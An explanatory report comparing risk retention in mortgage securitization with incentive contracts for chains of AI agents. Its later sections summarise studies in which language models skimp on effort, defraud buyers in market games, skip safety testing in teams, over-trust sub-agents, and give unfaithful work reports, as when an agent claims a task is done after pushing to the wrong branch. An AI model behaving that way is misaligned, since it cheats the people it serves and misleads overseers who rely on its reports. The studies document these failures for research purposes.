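| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, on loans they bought | $138 billion of demands collected or dropped | $76.1 billion by September 2015 |
| Their regulator, on private securities they bought | Suits against 18 institutions | $18.2 billion in settlements by the end of 2014 |
| ACE trust, 2006 | Losses of almost $330 million | Suit dismissed as late |
| Home Equity Asset Trust 2007-1 | 783 disputed loans | $66.39 million settlement |

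Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had several advantages over a private trust. Their warranties were standardized and generally stronger, so a court ruling on one contract helped them enforce others. Because they had bought the loans themselves, they didn't need to persuade a trustee or assemble 25% of the votes. They could also stop buying from a lender that refused to pay, and they had the government's support in court.

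Freddie Mac's experience with DLJ suggests these advantages mattered a great deal. As an investor in DLJ's private trust, Freddie Mac had to send its complaints through the trustee, and DLJ accepted only about 3% of the loans the trustee listed. The comparison isn't exact, because loans in private trusts also defaulted more often and had different warranties.

Claims were easiest to win when ordinary records could prove the breach. A servicer's payment history normally shows whether a borrower missed one of the first three payments, but the parties can argue for years about what a house was worth in 2006. Buyers had the best chance of recovering money when the breach was simple and provable, and the seller was still solvent and wanted to keep selling to them. A company that hires AI agents every day might have similar power over operators who want to keep its business, but a traveler who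 books one trip would not.

### Whether the claims made lenders too cautious

Before 2007, buyers hardly ever enforced warranties, so the warranties did little to prevent bad lending. Afterward, many lenders complained that the risk of having to buy back loans made it dangerous to lend even to good borrowers. Large banks withdrew from some government-insured lending or set stricter standards than the government required. They had particular reason to worry about mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, because a lender that knowingly submitted a false insurance claim could owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty of $5,000 to $11,000 per claim.

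Some evidence supports the complaint. A 2014 study by Hartman-Glaser and colleagues, which McCoy and Wachter cite, found that changes in the probability of repurchase requests helped explain tighter lending standards. Another study they cite estimated that lenders would have made 5.2 million more mortgages between 2009 and 2014 under 2001 standards. But that figure covers tightening for every reason, including lenders' own losses and fear of further defaults, so it doesn't measure how much lending the warranties prevented.

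In the ACE case, the Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, told the New York Court of Appeals that an unlimited period for claims would burden the housing market. The Federal Home Loan Bank of Boston and other investors answered that ending the repurchase obligation after six years would harm the recovering economy. The National Credit Union Administration Board, a federal regulator, added that buyers needed the obligation because they couldn't check the loans themselves.

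Both sides have a point, because the warranties did too little to discipline lenders during the boom and may have made them too cautious afterward. Some of the caution after 2008 was justified, and the warranties should have produced it years earlier. A lender that fears having to buy back a loan has good reason to verify the borrower's income. It has less reason to refuse a sound borrower, unless it expects buyers to use harmless errors as an excuse to return the loan if house prices fall.

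The banks' retreat also left more of the market to nonbank lenders with little capital, whose promises to buy back bad loans were worth less. McCoy and Wachter found no evidence that investors were paying less for loans from weaker sellers. They recommend shortening the time between a sale and any claim, and making sellers build up capital and reserves in good years so they can pay for buybacks in bad ones.

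## Risk retention rules and what they changed

A repurchase claim makes a seller pay only if someone finds the breach, proves it in time and sues a company that still has money. A seller that has kept part of the loans loses money when they go bad, even if nobody proves a breach. In section 941 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told regulators to make firms that securitize loans keep at least 5% of the credit risk. The European Union has a similar rule. Most American home loans are exempt from the US rule, so the best evidence on what it changed comes from mortgages on commercial buildings.

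### What a US sponsor has to keep

Six federal agencies approved the rule in October 2014, according to Orrick's *Regulators Jointly Approve Final Risk Retention Rule* (2014). It took effect for securities backed by home loans in December 2015 and for other kinds a year later. The duty to retain risk falls on the sponsor, the role Goldman Sachs played in the New Century deal, even though the broker and the lender knew more about the borrower. Under the final text in the Federal Register (2014), a sponsor can pass part of the stake to a lender that made at least 20% of the pool, only if the lender agrees.

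The sponsor can keep a vertical interest (5% of every slice), a horizontal interest (the slice that takes the first losses), or a combination that adds up to 5%, such as 2% vertical and 3% horizontal.

The rule measures a horizontal stake by its fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay for it, so the slice's face value can be more than 5% of the pool. Suppose investors expect a pool of 100 to lose 2.8. Leaving interest aside, the securities are together worth 97.2, and the sponsor has to keep a slice worth 5% of that, or 4.86. Because the slice will also absorb the expected losses of 2.8, its face value has to be about 7.7. A sponsor that expects losses of 6 or 7 still has a reason to check loans if its slice is 7.7, but not if its slice is 5, because those losses would wipe out the smaller slice anyway. In real deals the slice also collects surplus interest, which adds to its value and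 allows a smaller face amount.

The stake works as an incentive only if the sponsor keeps the risk, so the rule bars the sponsor from selling the stake to anyone but a majority-owned affiliate or hedging the credit risk of the particular loans. The sponsor may still hedge against changes in interest rates or, within limits, a broad market index. It may borrow against the stake only if it remains liable for the whole debt. Otherwise it could borrow most of the stake's value and let the creditor take the stake if the loans went bad.

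For home loans, these restrictions last at least five years. They then expire once the pool has shrunk to a quarter of its original balance, or after seven years in total at the latest. The five-year minimum would have covered the jump in payments on New Century's 2/28 loans. For most other loans, the restrictions last at least two years, and until both the loans and the securities have shrunk to about a third of their original balances.

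In commercial mortgage deals, specialist investors known as B-piece buyers had long bought the first-loss slice after examining the loans themselves. For these deals, the rule also lets one or two such buyers hold the slice in the sponsor's place if they pay cash, review every loan and keep the slice for at least five years.

### The exemption for qualified mortgages

A sponsor doesn't have to keep any of the credit risk if every loan in the pool is a "qualified residential mortgage". The Richmond Fed described this as perhaps the rule's most significant exemption. In 2011 regulators proposed limiting it to loans with a down payment of at least 20%, among other conditions. In the final rule they instead adopted the definition of a "qualified mortgage" from consumer protection law. The lender has to verify the borrower's income or assets, and the loan can't have certain risky features, such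 as a balance that grows over time. The definition doesn't include a minimum down payment or credit score.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are also exempt while they remain under government control. They guarantee the securities they issue, so they already bear the credit risk. For the rest of the market, Moody's analysts expected the rules to have no effect on the overall volume of home-loan securities, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Little Impact Expected from DFA's Risk-Retention* (2015). Qualified mortgages were exempt, and sponsors of other home loans were already keeping some risk.

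For home loans, regulators mostly replaced lenders' incentive to check borrowers with a legal requirement to do so. This works for hard information, because an examiner can look in the file for a pay slip or a tax return, but it does much less for soft information. Falling house prices did much of the damage after 2006, and a borrower with a documented income but no down payment is still vulnerable to them.

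The Federal Register's *Credit Risk Retention* (2021) announced that the agencies had reviewed the exemption and left it unchanged. The rule requires them to begin another review five years later, around the end of 2026. In March 2026, an executive order told the consumer finance regulator to consider treating more of the loans that smaller banks keep as qualified mortgages, according to PwC's *Capital proposals and mortgage executive order* (2026). Because the exemption uses the same definition as qualified mortgages, widening that definition could also widen the exemption. However, banks don't need the exemption for loans they keep, since the rule applies to loans they securitize.

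The housing regulator's agenda in July 2026 also included an item on risk retention that seemed to concern home loans, according to *Administration Posts Updated Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a notice from CREFC, a trade group for commercial property lenders. Most of the new items on financial regulators' agendas that month would loosen existing rules.

### Managers that never owned the loans

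Another large group, the managers of "open-market" collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), escaped through the courts. Some banks create CLOs from corporate loans on their own books. In an open-market CLO, a manager instead chooses the loans, and the CLO's legal entity buys them from banks and other sellers. The agencies reasoned that the manager "indirectly" transferred the loans by telling the entity what to buy, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Half Trillion Dollar Ruling* explains. They therefore required managers, or affiliates under the managers' control, to hold 5% of each CLO.

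The managers' trade association sued and won in the federal appeals court in Washington in February 2018. The court held that these managers are not "securitizers" under section 941 and need not retain any credit risk, according to Justia's summary in *The Loan Syndications and Trading Assoc. v. SEC* (2018). The statute applies to firms that sell or transfer assets into a deal, and a manager that never held the loans can't transfer them or "retain" part of them. The judges objected that the agencies' reading seemed to "stretch the statute beyond the natural meaning of what Congress wrote", as quoted in Shearman & Sterling's *CLO Managers* (2018).

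Banks that sell individual loans to an open-market CLO aren't securitizing them either, so the US rule doesn't require anyone in these deals to keep 5%. This matters less than it would for subprime mortgages, because managers usually earn part of their fee only after investors are paid, and the lead bank on a corporate loan has typically kept a share of it. But the manager picks the loans, and requiring a stake is meant to improve that decision. A rule that applies only to sellers won't cover firms that investors hire, and for the same reason it wouldn't cover the operators of AI agents.

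### The European rule and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Article 6 of the EU Securitisation Regulation also sets the stake at 5% but covers more deals. The original lender, the sponsor or another firm that owned the loans has to keep it. Instead of a vertical or first-loss stake, the firm can keep a random sample of the loans it planned to securitize, from a pool of at least 100. Because the sample is random, the firm can't keep only the good loans, and those it keeps are on average as risky as the rest of the pool.

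Article 6 also forbids deliberate adverse selection, in which a seller picks loans for a deal intending them to perform worse than comparable loans it keeps. The US rule has no equivalent ban, though an American sponsor that keeps a stake would share the losses from such a choice.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the stake | The sponsor, which can share it with a large lender | The original lender, the sponsor or another firm that owned the loans |
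| How the rule measures a first-loss stake | Fair value | Face value |
| How long the stake lasts | Five to seven years for home loans, often less for others | The life of the deal |
| Ordinary home loans | Exempt if every loan in the pool is a qualified mortgage | Covered |
| Open-market CLOs | Exempt since 2018 | Covered |
| Who checks compliance | Regulators | Regulators and the investors themselves |

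The requirement in the last row gives the European rule some force abroad. European institutions have to confirm that someone holds the stake before they invest, so an American CLO manager that wants to sell to them still has to arrange for someone to hold it.

The European Commission (2025) proposed changes to encourage securitization, while keeping risk retention and the ban on securitizing existing securitizations. One change would waive the retention requirement when certain public bodies guarantee enough of the first losses. By July 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed to set the required guarantee at 10% of a deal with the EU's "simple, transparent and standardised" label and 15% of any other deal, according to Walkers' *EU Securitisation Review* (2026). They had also removed banks from the list of eligible guarantors.

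A guarantee like this protects investors but doesn't make the lender careful. If the public body takes the first 10% of losses and the lender bears none, the lender has no more reason to check borrowers than New Century had after selling its loans. The guarantor would have to check borrowers itself or require the lender by contract to share the losses.

Negotiators also discussed shell companies that a sponsor might set up only to hold the 5%. Such a company would make no lending decisions, so EU law doesn't let a firm that exists only to securitize loans hold the stake as the loans' originator. The European Parliament called this "sole purpose test" an important safeguard against loopholes but wanted to adjust how it works.

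The EU's governments and Parliament reached a provisional deal in October 2026. It mainly changes how much capital banks must hold against securitizations, lowering the requirement for low-risk ones, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU securitisation deal balances simpler lending with tougher risk controls* (2026). It also adds a "resilient" category of securitizations and EU-level supervision of the independent firms that verify whether securitizations qualify for the "simple, transparent and standardised" label. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq from before the deal, the changes were unlikely to take effect before mid-2027. The existing regulation applies until they do.

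### Comparing deals with and without a stake

Before the US rule, some sellers kept more risk than others, and economists compared how their loans performed. Demiroglu and James (2012), in *How Important is Having Skin in the Game?*, used corporate ties as a sign of retained risk, because a group that includes both the lender and the sponsor or servicer bears more of any later losses. Default rates were significantly lower in these deals than in deals between unrelated firms. Investors also accepted lower initial yields on the securities, so they seem to have expected the difference.

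*Agency Conflicts and Residential Mortgage Securitization* (2017), a survey of the research for the Atlanta Fed, reports that low-documentation loans performed better when the issuer was affiliated with the lender. Soft information matters most for these loans, so the pattern is consistent with lenders screening more carefully when their own group has a stake in the loans. But it could also arise because information passes more easily between two parts of one company, or because a group sends its better loans to its own deals.

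Begley and Purnanandam (2016), in *Design of Financial Securities*, studied the size of the bottom slice, or equity tranche, in pre-crisis private home-loan deals. Among deals whose loans had similar observable risk, those with a larger equity tranche had significantly lower delinquency rates. The difference was concentrated in pools where the sponsor was more likely to know things that buyers didn't. Buyers also paid more for securities from deals with larger equity tranches than for others with the same credit rating.

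This result could mean that sponsors with more to lose checked their loans more carefully, or that sponsors who already knew their loans were good kept a larger stake to prove it, as in Leland and Pyle's model. A compulsory stake could make every sponsor check more carefully, but it would not improve loans if the stake had only been a signal. The size of the equity tranche is also an imperfect measure of a sponsor's stake, because the sponsor could sell that tranche later.

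*Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?* (Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani, 2019) studies resale in commercial mortgage securitization. Other investors relied on B-piece buyers, who bought the first-loss slices, to examine the loans. During the boom, these buyers could sell their slices to CDOs, including CDOs run by their own affiliates, and the rest of the market couldn't see how much risk they had shed. The more they sold, the more likely the safer slices of the same deal were to default. Sales to CDOs within 12 months of the deal accounted for the whole effect.

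The earlier example shows why resale would matter. The owner of a first-loss slice saves 1.2 by making a check that costs 0.5. If it plans to sell four-fifths of the slice within a year, it saves only 0.24, less than the check costs, so it has no reason to make it. Alternatively, buyers might have sold the slices they already knew were bad, which would produce the same pattern without any change in effort. In an earlier draft, Ashcraft and colleagues tried to rule this out using the fact that larger buyers found it easier to assemble a CDO, whatever the quality of a particular deal. The effect remained, though larger buyers may have differed in other ways.

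This is the strongest evidence for the US rule's limits on resale. It also helps explain why investors priced some stakes and not others, because they could look up whether a lender and a sponsor had the same owner but not whether a B-piece buyer had sold its stake.

A stake can also affect how a bank treats loans it has already made. *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior* compares European mortgages that the same bank securitized with and without keeping a stake. Among loans with similar characteristics at the same date, those in deals where the bank kept a stake defaulted less often, and the bank recovered more when they did default. Losses were about €112 a year lower per loan, or 0.07% of a €150,000 mortgage. Comparing loans from the same bank removes differences between careful and careless banks, but the bank may have chosen which loans went into which deals.

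### Commercial mortgages before and after the rule

Studies of the rule itself avoid part of this problem, because sponsors no longer choose whether to keep a stake. Furfine (2020), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, examined commercial mortgages before and after the rule took effect. He used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change among loans that a rule affects with the change among loans that it doesn't. This removes changes common to both groups, such as a rise in interest rates for every borrower.

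The amount of risk retained roughly tripled, so the rule forced a change. New loans were smaller relative to the value of the buildings, and the buildings' income covered the loan payments by a wider margin. Furfine reported in a 2018 draft that interest rates also rose markedly. Loans subject to the rule seemed less likely to get into trouble, even after he controlled for their recorded features.

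The lower loan-to-value ratios could reduce losses without any extra investigation. If a $10 million building loses a third of its value, it no longer fully covers a $7 million loan but still covers a $6.5 million one. Furfine also found fewer defaults after allowing for such differences, which is reasonably good evidence that lenders or B-piece buyers were screening loans using information that doesn't appear in the data.

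Selection could still explain some of the improvement. Lenders seem to have hurried to securitize loans in the months before the rule took effect. If they rushed out their weakest loans, the loans made before the rule would look unusually bad and the later ones better by comparison. Some risky borrowers may also have gone to lenders the rule didn't cover, which would make securitized loans safer without making lending as a whole safer.

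Safer loans also don't prove that the rule was worth its cost. Suppose a sponsor needs to earn two percentage points a year more on a 5% stake than an outside buyer would, because the stake ties up scarce capital. Across the whole pool, that adds 0.1 a year for every 100 lent, or about 1 over ten years. In the earlier example, the check is worth only 0.7 more than it costs, so the borrower could pay more for the stake than the better screening saves. Furfine's results show that both effects occurred, but not which was larger.

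In *Informational Efficiency in Securitization after Dodd-Frank*, Flynn, Ghent and colleagues (2020) studied what investors in this market could still learn from a sponsor's stake once the law had fixed its size. They found that the required level was high enough to bind, so sponsors could no longer signal quality by choosing how much to keep. Sponsors could still choose the form of the stake, and in their model, a sponsor that knows its loans are good shows this by keeping the first-loss slice.

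A simplified version uses two pools of 100, one that will lose 2.8 and one that will lose 4.0. Suppose investors assume that a sponsor with a vertical stake has the bad pool. Including the discount on the part it sells, that sponsor loses 3.94 if its pool is actually good and 4.0 if it is bad. A sponsor with a first-loss slice of 5 loses 2.8 or 4.0, plus the extra cost of holding a riskier asset. If that extra cost is 0.5, the owner of the good pool prefers the first-loss slice (3.3 against 3.94) and the owner of the bad pool prefers the vertical stake (4.0 against 4.5), so the investors' assumption is correct.

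Consistent with this, investors demanded a smaller premium over benchmark interest rates in deals where the whole stake was in the first-loss slice. In the model, the sponsor already knows the quality of its loans when it chooses which stake to keep, so the lower premium doesn't show that first-loss stakes made sponsors more careful. If a regulator required every sponsor to keep the first-loss slice, sponsors might have stronger incentives to check their loans, but investors could no longer treat the choice of stake as a signal of loan quality.

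### Whether 5% is enough

The 5% figure came partly from bargaining. The House Financial Services Committee halved a proposed 10% requirement for mortgages, according to GlobalCapital's *House Slashes Risk-Retention Requirement In Half*. James (2010), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities*, reviewed early studies and concluded that even modest stakes were associated with significantly lower loss rates, but questioned whether 5% would be enough.

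No single percentage can be right for every loan, because the same percentage stake gives a lender more reason to check a large loan than a small one, as it did for corporate loans. If a check cuts the chance of default by three percentage points and a default costs 40% of the loan, a lender with a 5% vertical stake saves $9,000 by checking a $15 million commercial mortgage. On a $300,000 home loan it saves $180, less than the usual price of an appraisal. The same stake may therefore do less for home loans than the results for commercial mortgages suggest, even without the exemption.

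A harder objection is that some firms with very large stakes still failed or needed rescuing. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS lost tens of billions of dollars, much of it on the top slices of CDOs they had kept. Only enormous mortgage losses could reach those slices, and the banks thought such losses practically impossible, so they had little reason to examine individual mortgages. A required first-loss stake would have been a better incentive, but it wouldn't have corrected their house price forecasts. It would also have left more early losses with banks, whose failures do more damage than a loss spread among many investors.

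In his 2011 lecture *Protecting Investors in Securitization Transactions*, Schwarcz argued that Dodd-Frank dealt with one flaw in securitization but did too little about others. Retention may even worsen one of them if investors rely on a seller's stake instead of doing their own checks. A stake can show that the seller believes in the loans, but the seller may be wrong.

Even a stake far above 5% can reward the wrong kind of effort. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues, 2025) studied CLOs backed by commercial property loans, a market of more than $100 billion. Sponsors of these CLOs keep all the slices below investment grade. The deals have tests that divert cash from the lower slices to the safer ones when too many loans go bad. The paper found that sponsors bought distressed loans out of the deals at face value and managed the tests to protect their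 own stakes.

Suppose a deal has $112 million of sound loans backing $100 million of senior securities, and a test requires at least $110 million. If a $5 million loan goes bad, the total falls to $107 million and the sponsor's slice stops receiving cash. If the sponsor buys the loan for $5 million when it is worth only $3 million, it loses $2 million but keeps receiving cash. The senior investors gain from the purchase, but they lose the early warning of a failed test and depend on the sponsor having enough money to buy the next bad loan.

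## Models and experiments on AI agents that hire other agents

A user can pay an AI agent's operator according to the result, which gives the operator a stake similar to keeping a slice of the loans in a mortgage securitization. Economists and computer scientists have begun to model such contracts and to test how language models respond to pay, to statements of responsibility and to one another's work.

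### Paying an agent a share of the result

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model a user who gives an agent a task and sees only the quality of the answer. The agent secretly chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend. It gains by padding its work if the user pays per token, and by doing as little as possible if the user pays a flat fee. Sreenivas and Larson therefore study a contract that gives the agent a share α of the value of its output.

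In their model, quality rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off. A language model with a ceiling of M and a speed of k turns x tokens into quality of

M × (1 − e^(−kx)).

Each token costs the agent c, in the same units as the value of the output. The agent spends nothing unless its share is above an activation threshold,

τ = c / (M × k).

This is the screening condition applied to the first token, which adds about M × k to quality and costs c. Above the threshold, the most profitable number of tokens for the agent is

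x = (1/k) × ln(α/τ),

and the resulting quality is M × (1 − τ/α). The user keeps the remaining 1 − α of the value and does best by offering a share of √τ.

Suppose a job done to the model's ceiling is worth $100 and the threshold is 0.04. The user's best offer is 20% of the value produced, and the agent then delivers 80% of the attainable quality. The user keeps $64, and the agent receives $16 and spends about $6.40 of it on tokens. Raising the share to 30% would lift quality to about 87%, but the user would keep only about $61. An agent that received the full value of its work would spend twice as much on tokens and reach 96%, so even the user's best contract leaves some worthwhile work undone.

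When the agent can choose between a cheap model and a more capable, expensive one, it may switch to the better model only above a certain share. To see where the agent would switch between real models, Sreenivas and Larson measured the accuracy of six small open-weight models at different token budgets. They used 2,962 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 12,032 multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro. The curve fitted the measurements closely once they allowed for the tokens a model uses before it gets any answers right.

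In one pairing, the smaller model had an accuracy ceiling of 50% on MATH, and the larger model had a ceiling of 82% at four times the price per token. The theory predicts that the agent switches to the larger model at a share of 36.7%, where accuracy on the fitted curves jumps from about 47% to about 70%. The user should offer the full 36.7%, because at the roughly 23% given by the square-root rule for the larger model, the agent would still use the smaller one. A learning algorithm that took the agent's role and learned by trial and error switched at 40.9%. For the same pair on MMLU-Pro, the predicted share was 58.9% and the learned share was 63.3%.

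These results do not show that commercial agents shirk. Sreenivas and Larson built the learning algorithm to maximize profit and set most of the larger models' prices so that a switch would occur. They also had an answer key, so checking quality cost the user nothing. They show that a fixed cost of checking would leave the best share unchanged, but in the example above, a user who had to spend more than $64 on checking would do better not to hire the agent.

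### A middle agent that adds nothing

In Sreenivas and Larson's model, the user hires the agent directly. A longer chain, which their paper does not cover, can be illustrated by adding a middle agent between the user and the agent that does the work. In this illustration, the middle agent adds nothing and chooses how much to pass on to maximize its own profit. If the user offers it a share a, it passes on √(a × τ) and keeps the rest.

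With the threshold still at 0.04, the user now does best by offering 25%. The last agent receives 10%, and quality falls to 60% of what is attainable. The table also shows the results with a second idle middle agent.

| | Direct contract | One middle agent | Two middle agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the user offers | 20% | 25% | about 29% |
| Share the last agent receives | 20% | 10% | about 7% |
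| Quality, as a share of the attainable | 80% | 60% | about 42% |
| What the user keeps of a $100 job | $64 | $45 | about $30 |

Each middle agent in this chain takes a margin, and the last agent works less because its share is smaller. This happens even though no agent lies or neglects a duty. Economists call the same problem double marginalization when a manufacturer and a shop each add a markup. Glode and Opp's case for longer chains doesn't apply here, because the quality of the work depends on what the last agent earns.

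The user could avoid much of the damage by writing the last agent's share into the contract, if she could verify that share. Competition between middle agents would also shrink their margins. A real middle agent may justify its cut by finding a better specialist. To leave the user as well off as if she had hired the original specialist directly, the middle agent in the example would have to find one whose ceiling was about 31% higher, at the same speed and price per token.

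### Why developers may create too many handoffs

The illustration takes the number of links as given. Hoshino's *The Price of Over-Delegation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, models developers who choose how finely to divide a job among agents. Each handoff can lose context, add to the cost of auditing and blur who is responsible for the final output. Before developers choose, a regulator sets the share of these costs that they must bear.

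Hoshino proved that if this share is below 100%, developers create more handoffs than would be best for everyone together. For example, suppose successive handoffs save a developer $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and each one costs $5 in lost context and extra checking. Only the first three save more than they cost. A developer that bears 30% of the cost pays $1.50 per handoff, so it makes all five, and the last two together cost $4 more than they save.

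Enforcing liability is expensive, so the best policy may be to make developers bear less than the full cost. In Hoshino's model, the regulator should raise the developers' share until enforcing a further increase would cost more than it gains. The loss that remains grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost would cut the loss by about three-quarters. Cheap ways of tracing a fault to the handoff that caused it could therefore reduce the loss substantially.

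The best number of handoffs can still be large. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models an agent that works well until its load passes a certain point and then makes more and more mistakes. A long job may need several such agents, and it makes sense to divide the work into smaller pieces when each handoff adds less overhead.

### Whether pay changes how models behave

These models assume that the agent responds to money, but a verbal promise of pay seems to do nothing by itself. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Offering money for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy. However, the language models never received any money, and they had no easier option that the offer might have led them to give up. They also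 added correctly every time even without the offer.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave models a choice between two payoffs, paid only in points. An agent could earn 0.35 by answering its own question, or pay a fee to uncover a hidden hazard in another agent's case. Uncovering the hazard let the team succeed, which was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a set share of that. With a fee of 0.10, the agent earned more by checking than by answering its own question only if its share was above 45%, although the team gained whatever the share.

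GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. It always checked when checking would gain it 0.05 and never when it would lose 0.05. Nemotron-3 Ultra was nearly as consistent. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46% of the cases where checking lowered its overall score, and Fable 5 did so in 98%. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they had understood the game. In some of their explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent.

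Fable 5 was less generous in another version of the game, where its partner did not follow a script. It checked in 56% of episodes when the fee was zero but only 6% when the fee was 0.15. A buyer who had tested it in the first version would have badly misjudged its behavior in the second.

When buyers can't see the quality of a service, a model selling it can cheat as well as skimp. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play sellers who knew whether each buyer had a big or a small problem. A treatment that cost the seller 6 solved either kind, and one that cost 2 solved only the small kind. Without rules, a seller could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

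Sellers tried to defraud buyers when told to be self-interested, and also when given no objective. Fraud almost disappeared when Erlei and Meub told the sellers to care about fairness or about everyone's total gain. Fraud persisted in markets that lasted 16 rounds, and letting buyers recognize sellers they had dealt with before had small and inconsistent effects. The buyers, also copies of GPT-5.1, mostly looked for low prices and ignored what those prices implied about the seller's incentives.

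In the one-round version, a liability rule brought every buyer into the market, but it did so by making it impossible for sellers to leave a problem unsolved. The result therefore doesn't show whether the threat of damages would make a model more careful. Sellers could still overcharge under the rule.

### Whether agents check one another's work

Agents can neglect checks even when none of them gains from it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. The agents in a team all ran on the same model and had the same goals.

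The teams' programs caught fewer cases, by 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about one for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at three points. So a user could not have predicted how well a team of a model's copies would do on one task from the model's general ability or its results on the other.

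Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviors, a single agent's average lead over the team shrank from 24 points to 4. The same behaviors explained much less of the gap on the news task. The researchers call this pattern diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part of the job, as its instructions usually require. Because the goals conflicted, programs that missed more sepsis cases also saved money, so the experiment measures how far the teams departed from what a single agent would choose, not simply a loss of quality.

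Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The approach that worked best was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole team.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that orchestrators made more errors when they used a weaker sub-agent's report than when they read the underlying record directly. With a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator, the difference disappeared. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that orchestrators acted on a risky answer in 72.0% of cases even after another sub-agent had contradicted it.

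An agent can give a misleading report without inventing any work. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some code, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the code to the wrong branch, so the person who asked for the change never received it. An orchestrator that saw only the 225 passed tests would have had good reason to accept the work, much as an investor had good reason to accept a high credit score.

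Hiring more agents can also improve checking. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared 600 review jobs in which an agent had to use sub-agents with 600 in which it could not. The agents with sub-agents read more of the material and reported more of the defects that the researchers had planted in it. The sub-agents added reading time to a job that one agent was leaving unfinished. In the sepsis experiment, the project manager assigned nobody to test the whole program, and that job went undone.

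### Telling a model that it is responsible

A simple remedy would be to tell each agent that it is responsible for the result, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) compared instructions that made a model individually responsible with ones that made it collectively responsible, and scored how well it detected problems, after subtracting false alarms. In one set of cases, a strongly worded instruction about individual responsibility raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9.3 percentage points, but two milder versions made almost no difference. A Claude model improved by 2.8 to 9.6 points. In another set of cases, about documentation, individual responsibility lowered both models' scores by 3 to 6 points.

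In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), telling an agent that it would be liable cut its misconduct rate from 70.3% to 57.6%. Leaving its goal implicit cut the rate further, to 44.2%, so the agent's pursuit of the goal was at least as much of a problem as its lack of accountability. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), Ying, Yan and colleagues found that a warning of responsibility helped with one model and backfired with another.

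Telling an agent plainly to do the check may be more useful than warning it about who is to blame. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) describes a mid-sized open model that often took an action without confirming that it had worked. Adding one sentence that told the model to verify its actions raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.59, while a long set of governance rules lowered it to 0.39. With only 20 tasks, however, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

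### When a helpful model acts like a self-interested agent

Contract theory treats the agent as a single party that wants money. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) defends this as a useful assumption but acknowledges that it partly conflates AI agents with their providers. The language model does the work, but the company that runs it chooses the model, its token budget and its instructions. If the company halves the token budget to save money, even a perfectly helpful model will do less checking. The theory predicts this correctly, even though the model has no interest in money. Only measurements of commercial services can show how often companies make such cuts.

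A model can also pursue profit itself if its instructions make profit the goal. Sreenivas and Larson told three language models to maximize profit and let them choose between the two Llama models. All three chose the larger one more often as their share of the output rose, as the theory predicts, but they used fewer tokens with it than would have maximized profit. A user would have received worse work from them than from an agent that calculated perfectly. In Erlei and Meub's default condition, a description of a market with payoffs was enough to make the sellers pursue profit.

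Training can also lead agents to choose a cheap model. Sreenivas and Larson's learning algorithm settled on the cheap model at low shares only because that choice had earned more. A company that tuned its agents on profit per task could get the same behavior without asking for it. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents' aims to become harder to know as more of them work for different people and organizations, or on behalf of other agents.

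If the company behind the agent makes these choices, the prospect of future business may affect them more than anything in the prompt. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models competing companies that choose an AI model and how much to verify its answers, and finds that the threat of losing future profits can make verification worthwhile. In the hotel booking example, skipping a five-cent check on 100 bookings saves the operator $5 and causes about one extra wasted room. The operator should run the checks if that mistake would lose it a customer worth more than $5 in future profit. But the traveler deals only with her assistant, so the threat works only if someone further up the chain can trace the wasted room to the operator that booked it.

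## Measurements of services that resell AI models

A relay is the easiest link in an AI chain to check from outside. It sells access to a named model that the developer usually also sells directly, so a researcher can put the same questions to both sellers and compare the answers. Audits published in 2026 found that many relays gave answers that differed from the developers' own. They also showed that an audit can easily flag an honest relay by mistake or miss a dishonest one.

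### What the buyer can't see

The specialist agent in the hotel example sends its relay a request that names a model. The relay decrypts the request, forwards it to a supplier of its choice, and returns the answer with a model name and a count of the tokens used. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the relay can swap the model, add instructions or edit the answer on the way. It also controls the model name and token count that the buyer sees. If several relays handle the request, the buyer can't tell from a bad answer which relay caused the problem.

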